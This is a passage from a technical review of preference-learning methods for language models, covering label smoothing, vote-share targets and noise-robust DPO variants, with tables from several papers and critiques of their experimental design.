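| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, w = 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, w = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, w = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote distribution | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The best smoothing rate reduced KL divergence a little over half as much as training on the vote shares did. No rate noticeably improved the entropy correlation, because smoothing makes every target equally uncertain. At w = 0.5, smoothing did slightly better than the vote shares on the third of test items where people disagreed most, with a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but much worse on the third where they disagreed least, at 0.265 against 0.121.

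Kohli then repeated the training with fewer annotators. Three per item gave a divergence of 0.154 and a correlation of 0.569, both better than any smoothing rate achieved. Ten annotators gave 91% of the possible improvement in divergence and 74% in correlation, and twenty gave 94% and 89%. These runs still used all 100 votes on the validation items to decide when to stop training, so a project with only three votes per item might do somewhat worse. On the other hand, the smoothed labels were the majority verdicts of 100 people, whereas most preference datasets have only one person's choice to smooth.

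### Scaling the margin by preference strength

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, accept that targets should be soft but argue that cross-entropy is a poor way to use them in a language model. Their alternative, GDPO, changes the likelihoods inside the DPO loss. It replaces the probability of the chosen answer with a weighted geometric average, π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and the probability of the rejected answer with the same average with the exponents swapped. It makes the same replacement in the reference model and ignores the normalizing constants. On taking logarithms, the difference between the two averages is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times the original difference, so the loss becomes

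loss = −log σ((2p − 1)h).

A unanimous pair keeps its full margin, a nine-to-one pair has its margin multiplied by 0.8, and an even split contributes nothing. The gradient weights show how this differs from cross-entropy on the same shares:

| Share for A | Cross-entropy, h = 0 | GDPO, h = 0 | Cross-entropy, h = 4 | GDPO, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.400 | −0.082 | 0.031 |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.282 | 0.067 |
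| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.482 | 0 |

The two losses start with identical updates but differ as the margin grows. Cross-entropy reduces the margin once the model is more confident than the voters. GDPO keeps increasing it for any share above one half, so its best margin is infinite. At a margin of h = 4, GDPO increases the margin of a seven-to-three pair more strongly than that of a nine-to-one pair. GDPO uses the share to set how much a pair counts, and doesn't aim to make the trained model's preference match it.

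Furuta and colleagues defend this by pointing to a mismatch between modeling preferences and writing text. Cross-entropy trains a model to match preference probabilities accurately, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most probable continuation. Their example is a choice among 100 actions whose reward is a linear function of their position, with training data clustered around the 20th and 70th actions. Cross-entropy fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most probable action had a low reward. DPO and GDPO moved probability toward high-reward actions.

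The example depends on β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference. Furuta and colleagues computed each policy as the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the learned reward, which corresponds to β = 1. A smaller β would move the cross-entropy policy toward high-reward actions too, without making its reward less accurate. The example shows that an accurate reward with a strong penalty gives a cautious policy, which a trainer may or may not want.

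Their experiments with text provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on six datasets and compared its answers with those of the larger PaLM 2-L. The cDPO column shows results for cross-entropy with a soft target for each pair.

| Training data | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
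| Anthropic harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan (everyday plans) | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, high-confidence pairs removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, mostly low-confidence pairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

GDPO had the highest win rate on every dataset. Cross-entropy came close to plain DPO on the summaries and dialogues but fell well behind it where moderate preferences were common. Yet on Plasma Plan, cross-entropy was on average the most accurate of the three methods at predicting which answer the labels favored. Furuta and colleagues call this combination of good prediction and weaker text a mismatch. The problem may not extend to every loss, because a version of IPO with soft targets beat ordinary IPO on harmlessness, 81.9% to 80.4%, though it lost on the summaries.

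Furuta and colleagues got their soft labels from an AI rater, PaLM 2-L. They asked it which answer was better and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options over both orders of presentation. They derived the binary labels for plain DPO from the same probabilities and also used PaLM 2-L to judge the final answers. These probabilities measure one model's confidence, which can be 0.95 on a pair that divides people evenly. They left human votes to future work. Their results are therefore a fair comparison of losses on one rater's confidence, but they don't establish how cross-entropy performs on human vote shares.

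### Reward models trained on human votes

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on shares of human votes and on majority labels, then tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known winners. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Votes and model size | Accuracy, shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier, shares | Brier, majority |
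|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |

Vote shares gave higher accuracy in three of these six comparisons and a better Brier score in four. The test isn't well suited to finding their benefit, because Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with evenly split votes, where a share differs most from a forced choice, and RewardBench treats one answer in each pair as correct. Still, these results give little reason to expect vote shares to improve ordinary accuracy.

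Fang and colleagues also criticize the Bradley–Terry model itself, which can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, so that a divisive pair looks like a close call. Their model gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and sets the probability of preferring A to

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split can now arise from means 0.25 apart with a combined deviation of 1, or from means 2.5 apart with a combined deviation of 10. Comparisons alone can't fix the scale, because multiplying every mean and deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

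The fix is to also rate each answer as low, middle or high, using two thresholds. The probabilities of passing these thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, r and s. On MultiPref, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.7% with ordinary vote-share training to as much as 82.1%. The ratings for that result came from an external reward model that scored 93.1% on the same benchmark by itself, so some of the gain probably comes from copying a more accurate model.

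### Ratings of strength from one annotator

In some datasets, annotators rate how much better the chosen answer is. Trainers sometimes convert these ratings into soft labels by hand, for example 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that such numbers are arbitrary and don't follow from any model of how people choose a rating. They propose learning thresholds on the reward difference instead. The probability of a rating is then the probability that the reward difference, plus noise, falls between the two neighboring thresholds for that rating.

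Suppose "slightly better" covers readings from 0.5 to 1.5. The probability of that rating peaks at σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.245, when the reward difference is 1, the midpoint of the interval. A single "slightly better" therefore has a finite best reward difference, even without smoothing. Only the strongest rating is still most likely at an infinite difference. But the strength of one person's preference is different information from a vote share, since an annotator may strongly prefer an answer that half the population dislikes.

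Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Their main method, which uses thresholds symmetric around zero, had higher average RewardBench accuracy than hand-set soft labels in five of the six combinations. The gap ranged from 12 points (84.3% against 72.2%) to 0.2 points (80.7% against 80.5%). In the sixth, soft labels led by 4 points. Compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model, the method made 35% fewer errors, and the average margin on errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of the drop in margin may come from a penalty on the size of the thresholds, which tends to shrink all reward differences, including the correct ones.

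They also corrupted the training ratings in two ways. Shifting ratings by one level had little effect. Average accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every corruption rate up to 100%, compared with 84.3% when training on clean data. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so this tests errors of degree and provides little evidence about flipped labels. Replacing ratings at random is closer to flipping labels. The model performed as well with 25% of ratings replaced as it did with clean data, and it still learned something useful at 50%. If the replacements were drawn uniformly from the seven levels, those rates would reverse about 11% and 21% of clear preferences.

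### Planning for an inaccurate share

A trainer may have a share but not fully trust it. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, handle this by assuming the worst within limits. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts with an observed share q and uses the probability p that gives the current model the highest loss, subject to

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q).

The trainer chooses ρ, which sets how much error to allow in q, the share of votes for A. The worst case is a lower share for A, q − √(ρq(1 − q)), if the model favors A, and a higher share if it favors B. Finding the worst case adds almost no computation. The allowed error has the same form as the standard error of a share, so setting ρ = 1/n allows for one standard error with n annotators.

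With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO lowers a share of 0.9 to 0.805 when the model ranks the majority's answer higher, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.42. For a share of 0.6, the permitted range extends below one half, so the adjusted target favors whichever answer the model ranks lower, and the best margin is 0. The same holds for every share between about 0.35 and 0.65. In effect, DPO-PRO ignores small majorities, while plain cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce them.

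For a single hard label, q(1 − q) is 0 and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. The same happens with a unanimous vote of three people, even though it's weak evidence of real agreement. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing hard labels first. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a label that contradicts the model at h = −4 then has a gradient weight of 0.977, compared with 0.982 under the plain loss. Optimizing for the worst case limits overconfidence but does little to reduce the influence of a wrong label. *TPO* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to hard labels directly, using a different measure of distance. This produces a one-sided penalty on the margin that keeps it from growing without bound, much as smoothing does.

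Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with shares that came from a reward model. They then mixed in reversed preferences at a flip rate ε. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' answers against the dataset's chosen ones:

| Flip rate ε | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| 0.3 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 33.5% |
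| 0.6 | 27.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did better only at ε = 0.6, where the labels are wrong more often than right and any method that learns less from them has an advantage. On win rates computed with a reward model, it led at 0 and 0.6 but trailed DPO slightly at 0.3, although Kim and colleagues describe it as ahead at every level. In a second task, designing priorities for a maternal health phone service, it won 63.9% of comparisons at ε = 0.3 and 35.3% with clean data, while DPO won 45.0% and 55.0%, respectively. A method shouldn't improve that much when its labels get worse, so these results may be largely random variation.

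### The cost of repeated votes

Ten votes per pair cost about ten times as much as one, so a fixed budget covers fewer pairs. OpenAI's summarization team chose one label per comparison for this reason. Singh and colleagues reply that multiple votes are scarce mainly because standard training methods don't use them. They point to the politeness data, where an average of 6.7 annotators per item was enough to improve the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement by 24%.

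This shows that extra votes help when the set of items is fixed. Kohli also held the items fixed, and acknowledges that the results don't show how to divide a budget between more items and more votes. The best division depends on how well a network pools information from similar pairs. If it pools information well, one label on each of ten similar pairs provides much of the same information about how votes split as ten votes on one pair, and also covers more prompts. Repeated votes are most valuable on pairs unlike any others in the data.

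### Who holds which preference

An accurate share still doesn't identify who disagrees. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 60% prefer an informal tone. The proportion who want both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same shares. Without the annotators' identities, no method can recover the groups from the votes.

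A model trained on a 60–40 split also does not produce the two kinds of answer in that proportion. The split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the majority's answer by about 58. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, the trained model would choose the majority's answer about 98% of the time when it gave one of the two, even though the training target represented the minority accurately.

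Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models, each with its own consistent view, so that the share of models favoring an answer matches the share of people who do. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, three of five models would too. Each reward model could then be used to train a separate language model, and users could choose among them. The researchers prove that a small collection can approximately match the shares, and that the number of models needed grows in inverse proportion to the average squared error allowed. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, even when the exact shares are known. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the error that the earlier ones leave. It matched the votes more closely than the best possible single reward that only picks a winner for each pair.

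## Whether smoothing helps when labels are flipped on purpose

Nobody knows how many labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers who want to measure the harm they do usually add their own errors. They treat the existing labels as correct, flip a chosen share of them, train on the result, and test the model against the original labels or an independent judge. They therefore know the flip rate ε. If every label is also equally likely to be flipped, the data meet the assumption behind Mitchell's proposal, and smoothing should do well if it corrects for random flips.

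In theory, smoothing can either help or hurt when labels are flipped on purpose. It brings the target closer to the true preference when a network learns each pair separately, but moves it further away when the network averages over many similar pairs.

The original labels usually contain errors too. If 10% of them are wrong, flipping 20% of all the labels at random leaves 26% wrong, but the researcher still reports a flip rate of 20%.

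### Film reviews with a known reward

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program to define the true preference. They took the first 20 tokens of reviews from IMDb, a film website, and had gpt2-large, an early OpenAI language model, write four continuations of each, which gave six pairs per prompt. A separate sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was, and the higher-scoring one in each pair counted as preferred. After dropping pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, they had 12,000 pairs and used 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped each label with probability 0.4.

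Each method below trained gpt2-large for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. The table shows the classifier's average score for the reviews each trained model wrote.

| Steps | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
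| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. With 40% of labels flipped, cDPO scored 5 points lower than plain DPO, and rDPO appeared to lose nothing.

These averages are close to the fraction of reviews that were positive. DPO's final score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what scores of only 0 or 1 would have at that average, and the same holds for cDPO. So about 12% of DPO's reviews were negative, compared with about 17% of cDPO's.

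Which method scores higher depends on when training stops. DPO led at four of the five checkpoints, but by step 400 it had fallen from 0.93 to 0.72, which put cDPO 10 points ahead. That drop was larger than the gap between the two methods at any checkpoint. DPO then recovered to 0.88. Smoothing made the score steadier, with cDPO staying between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

### How far each loss lets the model move

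Ray Chowdhury and colleagues take these scores as confirmation that cDPO can't offset the noise, but most of the ranking has a simpler explanation. The classifier always prefers the more positive review, and all 10,000 pairs share sentiment as a feature, so the network can average over many labels. After the flips, the labels favor the better review about 60% of the time. Each loss has a best margin for a 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, which the researchers used for every method in the DPO family, that margin determines how much the model can raise the odds of the better review relative to its reference.

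The paper doesn't report the smoothing rate for this experiment. The table assumes that α = 0.4, the value Mitchell's rule would give, and that rDPO used the true flip rate.

| Loss | Best margin | Factor on the odds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 58 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 22,000 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | no limit | no limit | 0.99 |

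The final scores follow the factors almost exactly. cDPO and IPO, which allow nearly the same change, scored within 2 points of each other at every checkpoint. With α = 0.1 instead, cDPO's factor would be 25, still below DPO's.

On this reading, cDPO scored low because its target kept the model close to the reference, not because the flipped labels harmed it more. A smaller β would have let the model move further. With α = 0.4, cDPO would need a β of about 0.02 to let the model move as far as DPO allows at 0.1. Lowering β for plain DPO might also have closed some of its gap to rDPO. The experiment can't separate the benefit of correcting the labels from the benefit of letting the model move further, because every method used the same β.

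The task also understates the harm of a large change to the model, because only sentiment counts toward the score. A model that wrote the same cheerful sentence every time would do very well. The task is close to ideal for rDPO too, since rDPO's correction needs many labels to average over and thousands of labels here bear on the same judgment about sentiment.

### The opposite result with a separate reward model

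In a second version of the experiment, the same researchers trained a reward model on the flipped pairs and then trained the language model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Smoothing the reward model's targets raised the final score from 0.78 with the plain loss to 0.87, while the corrected loss reached 0.94. With clean labels, PPO reached 0.99.

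One possible reason is that shrinking the rewards matters less here. In DPO, the target margin directly limits how far the language model can move. In theory, the same limit applies to a policy trained against a shrunken reward, because halving every reward difference has the same effect as doubling β. But these runs made only one pass over the training data, and PPO may have stopped well before reaching that limit. Common implementations also rescale the learning signal within each batch, which partly cancels the effect of smaller rewards. The result then depends mainly on whether the reward model ranks reviews correctly. Smoothing could improve that ranking by discouraging the reward model from memorizing flipped labels, while barely reducing how far the policy moves.

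The DPO runs also used a learning rate of 0.001, about 70 times that of the reward model. DPO's fall and recovery around step 400 suggest its training was unstable, and a comparison at a lower learning rate might have given a different result.

The third possible explanation is chance. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report one score per method and don't say how many times they repeated the training. The spread they give is across generated reviews, so it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. DPO's score moved by 21 points within a single run, so a 9-point gap between two PPO runs could easily arise by chance. The first explanation seems to me the most interesting hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't test it.

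### Flipped soft labels

In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues also flipped labels in their Plasma Plan dataset of everyday plans. The table shows how often each model's plan beat one written by the larger PaLM 2-L.

| Flip rate ε | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 0.2 | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 0.3 | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

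cDPO trails plain DPO by 9 to 10 points at every rate, which looks like strong evidence against smoothing. But cDPO here again means training on a separate soft label for each pair, and a flip turns a label of 0.7 into 0.3. The experiment therefore compares soft labels with hard ones under noise, and has no model trained on hard labels with one smoothing rate.

The flips don't explain the gap, since cDPO was already 7 points behind without them. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, DPO lost 3.6 points, GDPO lost 4.4 and cDPO lost 5.3. Furuta and colleagues conclude that GDPO mitigates the noise. It had the highest score at every flip rate, but DPO's score fell the least.

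In a second version of the test, which is closer to uniform smoothing, the researchers replaced each soft label with its average over possible flips instead of flipping it at random. Averaging this way is the same as smoothing the label at α = ε. cDPO's win rate fell from 76.0% with the original soft labels to 73.3%, 72.1% and 71.9% at flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Smoothing the soft labels further seems to have lowered the win rate by a few points, though with 861 test prompts and one training run per setting, the smaller differences could be noise.

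The sample outputs suggest one way a conservative target could lower the score. For the goal "grab other dirty laundry", DPO's model wrote six steps, GDPO's seven and cDPO's three. For another goal, the counts were eight, eleven and six. The judge's instructions called for complete and informative plans, which favors longer ones. A model that stays closer to its reference may have learned less of what this judge rewards, though two examples don't establish a pattern.

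### Larger models and ordinary preference data

Two other studies compare cDPO with plain DPO on standard preference datasets. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) flipped labels at random in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and their summaries with the dataset's preferred summaries. Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features of each pair and had AI judges compare each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The scores are win rates in percent.

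| Source | Model and data | DPO, 20% flipped | cDPO, 20% flipped | DPO, 40% flipped | cDPO, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 86.2 | 63.6 | 82.7 | 58.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 68.3 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8 | 56.6 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
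| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 46.1 | 50.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 42.4 | 47.4 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 56.4 | 66.1 | 64.4 | 67.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 30.0 | 62.3 | 26.9 | 49.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 62.9 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 45.8 | 47.8 | 35.4 | 34.6 |

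In Liang and colleagues' experiments, smoothing did worse in all six comparisons on Mistral-7B and better in five of six on Llama-2-7B. Many of the gaps are small relative to sampling error. AlpacaEval, which they used for the two dialogue datasets, has 805 prompts, so the difference between two models has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. For the summaries, the error is probably 3 points or more. Four of the twelve gaps are more than twice their sampling error, three against smoothing and one in its favor.

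Xu and colleagues' results favor smoothing much more consistently. They also tested Pythia-1B with 10% and 30% of labels flipped, and cDPO won all four of those comparisons. It won ten of their twelve comparisons overall, tied one and lost one.

Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback appears in both sets of experiments. Smoothing lowered scores by 23 to 24 points in one and changed them by 2 points or less in the other. The two teams used different starting models, opponents and kinds of flip, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the large loss can't be a general property of smoothing on that model and dataset. Liang and colleagues' cDPO was 14 points behind before they flipped any labels, which suggests that the loss came more from its training settings than from the flips.

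Smoothing tends to help most where plain DPO does worst. Its biggest gains are on HH_Golden, where DPO won less than a third of its comparisons, and its biggest losses are where DPO won more than 80%. This pattern would make sense if smoothing mainly protected against failed training. But some of it would appear by chance, because a DPO run that happens to go badly both lowers DPO's score and widens cDPO's lead.

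### Losing less because there is less to lose

Researchers often measure robustness by how much a score falls as flips increase, and cDPO does better by this measure than it does in the table. As added flips rose from zero to 40%, cDPO's score fell less than DPO's in five of Liang and colleagues' six combinations of model and data. On Llama-2-7B summaries, DPO lost 21.6 points and cDPO lost 9.2. The exception was Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where cDPO lost 17.4 points and DPO lost 7.9.

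Mathematically, we should expect a smaller fall whether or not smoothing is useful, because smoothing at α = 0.1 reduces the effect of both flipped and correct labels on the average target by a fifth.

Liang and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if random flips leave its best solution unchanged. They show that cDPO meets this definition only at α = 0.5, where smoothing removes all the information in the labels. rDPO meets it only when the trainer's ε equals the true flip rate. They suggest that neither method reliably helped partly because of these limits and partly because both keep training on the wrong labels.

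rDPO did do better than cDPO in ten of the twelve comparisons with added flips. Its advantage over plain DPO was less consistent. It scored higher in all six comparisons on Llama-2-7B, by 1 to 11 points, but in only three of six on Mistral-7B, by 3 points at most. The near-perfect recovery on film reviews did not carry over to these datasets.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip by features such as answer length, so similar pairs were likely to flip together. This breaks the assumption behind uniform smoothing, that every label is equally likely to be flipped. A network can't average out these errors, because most labels in the affected group are wrong.

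Test accuracies on HH_Golden, a dataset of Anthropic's prompts with improved preferred answers, suggest that the models learned the errors as if they were a rule.

| Flip rate | DPO accuracy | cDPO accuracy | DPO win rate | cDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 34.1% | 57.0% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 30.0% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 26.9% | 49.1% |

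A model that copied the flipped labels perfectly would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on clean test pairs, and both methods score close to these figures. With random flips, a model that learned the general pattern could have stayed near the 99% that DPO reached on clean data.

Smoothing barely changed accuracy, so it can't have repaired the labels, yet it raised the win rate by 17 to 32 points. With 10% of labels flipped, plain DPO still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, but the judge preferred its answers to its starting model's only about a third of the time. The preferred and rejected answers in this dataset come from different sources and are easy to tell apart, so the margins can grow quickly. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor writing in this experiment to overfitting. Limiting the margin is a natural remedy for overfitting and would help regardless of which labels are wrong.

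The result was similar but milder on the larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, cDPO's accuracy was 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than DPO's, and its win rate was between 0.8 points lower and 2 points higher. The unexplained problem with DPO on HH_Golden didn't occur to the same degree on UltraFeedback.

### Who set the smoothing rate

When the flip rate ε is known, experiments can test how the best smoothing rate α depends on it. If smoothing works by discounting each label according to its chance of being wrong, the best α should rise with ε. Wei and colleagues' analysis predicts the reverse for a network that pools many labels. If smoothing only prevents overconfidence, the best α may hardly depend on ε. The results tables in all these papers report only one cDPO score per condition, so they can't distinguish these explanations or show whether a different α would have changed the ranking.

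The researchers put more effort into tuning their own methods. Liang and colleagues compared three values of their loss's main setting and three filtering rates. Furuta and colleagues tried β values from 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO and GDPO. They then used 0.3 for GDPO on most datasets, including Plasma Plan, but kept DPO's value of 0.1 for cDPO. In a separate experiment on real dialogues, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four flip rates for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and reused it as cDPO's smoothing rate. The best setting for rDPO need not be the best for cDPO, since the two losses change the labels in opposite directions.

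With the same β, DPO and cDPO don't move equally far from their reference model. Suppose careful annotators would all agree on a large group of pairs and 20% of the labels are flipped. The best margin is 1.39 under the plain loss and 1.05 with smoothing at α = 0.1, so cDPO would need a β of 0.075 to move as far as DPO does with a β of 0.1. The published comparisons show what happens when a trainer switches smoothing on and changes nothing else. They are less useful for judging whether smoothing is better than raising or lowering β.

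Training length also matters. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, Liang and colleagues' Mistral-7B model fell from 56.8% after one pass of DPO to 48.6% after three, and Llama-2-7B fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Their main comparison uses first-pass scores, which is reasonable if a trainer would stop there. But any protection that smoothing gives against overfitting should be most visible in later passes, and their breakdown by pass covers only DPO and ROPO, not smoothing.

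### Seeds, judges and interests

None of these papers reports how much the gap between DPO and cDPO varies across repeated training runs. Furuta and colleagues ran one seed per setting. Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five runs, each on 1,000 randomly drawn test pairs, which captures variation from the test sample but not from training. Flips alone also can't explain how their win rates change. DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B fell from 60.1% at 10% flips to 56.4% at 20%, then rose to 64.7% at 30%.

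If the 7-point standard deviation between seeds in Cho and colleagues' check were typical, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Larger gaps between DPO and uniformly smoothed cDPO appear only in Liang and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback and Xu and colleagues' results on HH_Golden. One of these favors DPO and the other favors cDPO.

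The film-review experiment has the most reliable judge, because the classifier that scored the reviews also defined the true preference. The other experiments used language models as judges. Furuta and colleagues used PaLM 2-L both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. When they compared its choices with people's, the two agreed on 81.3% of 861 pairs of plans. That is good agreement, but people still disagreed with almost one choice in five, so a systematic preference for longer plans in the judge could account for a gap of several points.

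All four papers propose a competitor to cDPO, so readers should be cautious about the size of each new method's lead. This affects the comparison between cDPO and plain DPO less directly, since both are baselines that the new method is supposed to beat. Bias in that comparison more likely comes from unequal care in setting up the two baselines. Plain DPO has well-tested public recipes, and for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback without added flips, Liang and colleagues used the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which its own developers had tuned. cDPO had no comparable recipe, and none of the researchers running the tests had a stake in its doing well.

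## Whether smoothing helps on real human comparisons

Flipping labels at random creates exactly the errors that smoothing and rDPO assume. People may disagree for other reasons, so results on artificial flips apply to real data only if real disagreement resembles random flipping. The usual evidence on this is how often annotators agree, because a dataset with many wrong labels should also have many disagreements.

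### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose every pair has a clear right answer, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for ε gives

ε = ½ (1 − √(2A − 1)).

OpenAI's 72.6% agreement then implies that 16.4% of labels are wrong, and Anthropic's 63% implies 24.5%. Both error rates are well above the smoothing value of 0.1 that trainers often use.

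Anthropic's figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, but the formula treats the two groups as equally accurate, so interpreting the figure requires an extra assumption about how often the researchers were wrong. The crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time if the researchers never made mistakes, and about 34% of the time if the researchers were wrong 10% of the time.

The formula also assumes that annotators err independently. If a fluent but false response misleads both annotators, they choose the same wrong label, and the formula does not count the error.

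### The same agreement without errors

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but some pairs are toss-ups and everyone agrees on the rest. Two annotators disagree on half of the toss-ups. Agreement is then 72.6% if 55% of pairs are toss-ups and 63% if 74% are. The table shows combinations of errors and toss-ups that produce the two published rates.

| Independent error rate | Toss-ups needed for 72.6% agreement | Toss-ups needed for 63% agreement |
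|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 74% |
| 5% | 44% | 68% |
| 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 15% | 8% | 47% |

If annotators make errors independently and at the same rate, their agreement rate gives only an upper limit on that error rate. OpenAI's agreement rate is compatible with any error rate from 0 to 16.4%.

Consistent differences between two groups can also lower agreement. Researchers and crowdworkers would agree on 63% of pairs if each group applied its own standards perfectly and those standards conflicted on the other 37%. *DeDPO* (2026) describes a similar situation in training image generators, where an AI model supplies some of the preferences. It finds systematic differences between the AI model's choices and people's, distinguishes them from random flips, and corrects for them with a smaller set of human labels.

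Collecting a third vote on each pair doesn't help separate errors from toss-ups, because the chance that three annotators are unanimous is 1.5A − 0.5, whatever mixture of the two produced the agreement rate A. A fourth vote does help. At 72.6% agreement, four votes would split evenly on 11% of pairs if every pair had a 16.4% error rate, and on 21% if 55% of pairs were toss-ups and the rest had no errors. But, as in the running example, no number of votes can distinguish errors at a constant rate from a sincere minority of the same size.

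The right smoothing rate depends on what the trainer wants to predict. With one label per pair and no other information, the chance that a second annotator would make the same choice is the agreement rate. OpenAI's agreement rate was 0.726, so the best target for predicting that choice is 0.726, or α = 0.274, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Mitchell's rule is instead meant to predict the answer the annotator would have given without the error, so α is at most 0.164. Both calculations treat each label in isolation, and a network that pools similar pairs needs less smoothing.

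### Papers that treat disagreement as noise

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces rDPO by observing that annotators disagree, make mistakes and sometimes reverse labels. It models all three as random flips and says, without giving evidence, that a flip rate between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. On pairs where one response is clearly better, two annotators who flip labels independently at those rates would agree between 90.5% and 68% of the time. On data full of toss-ups, a trainer who followed this advice would be treating legitimate disagreement as error.

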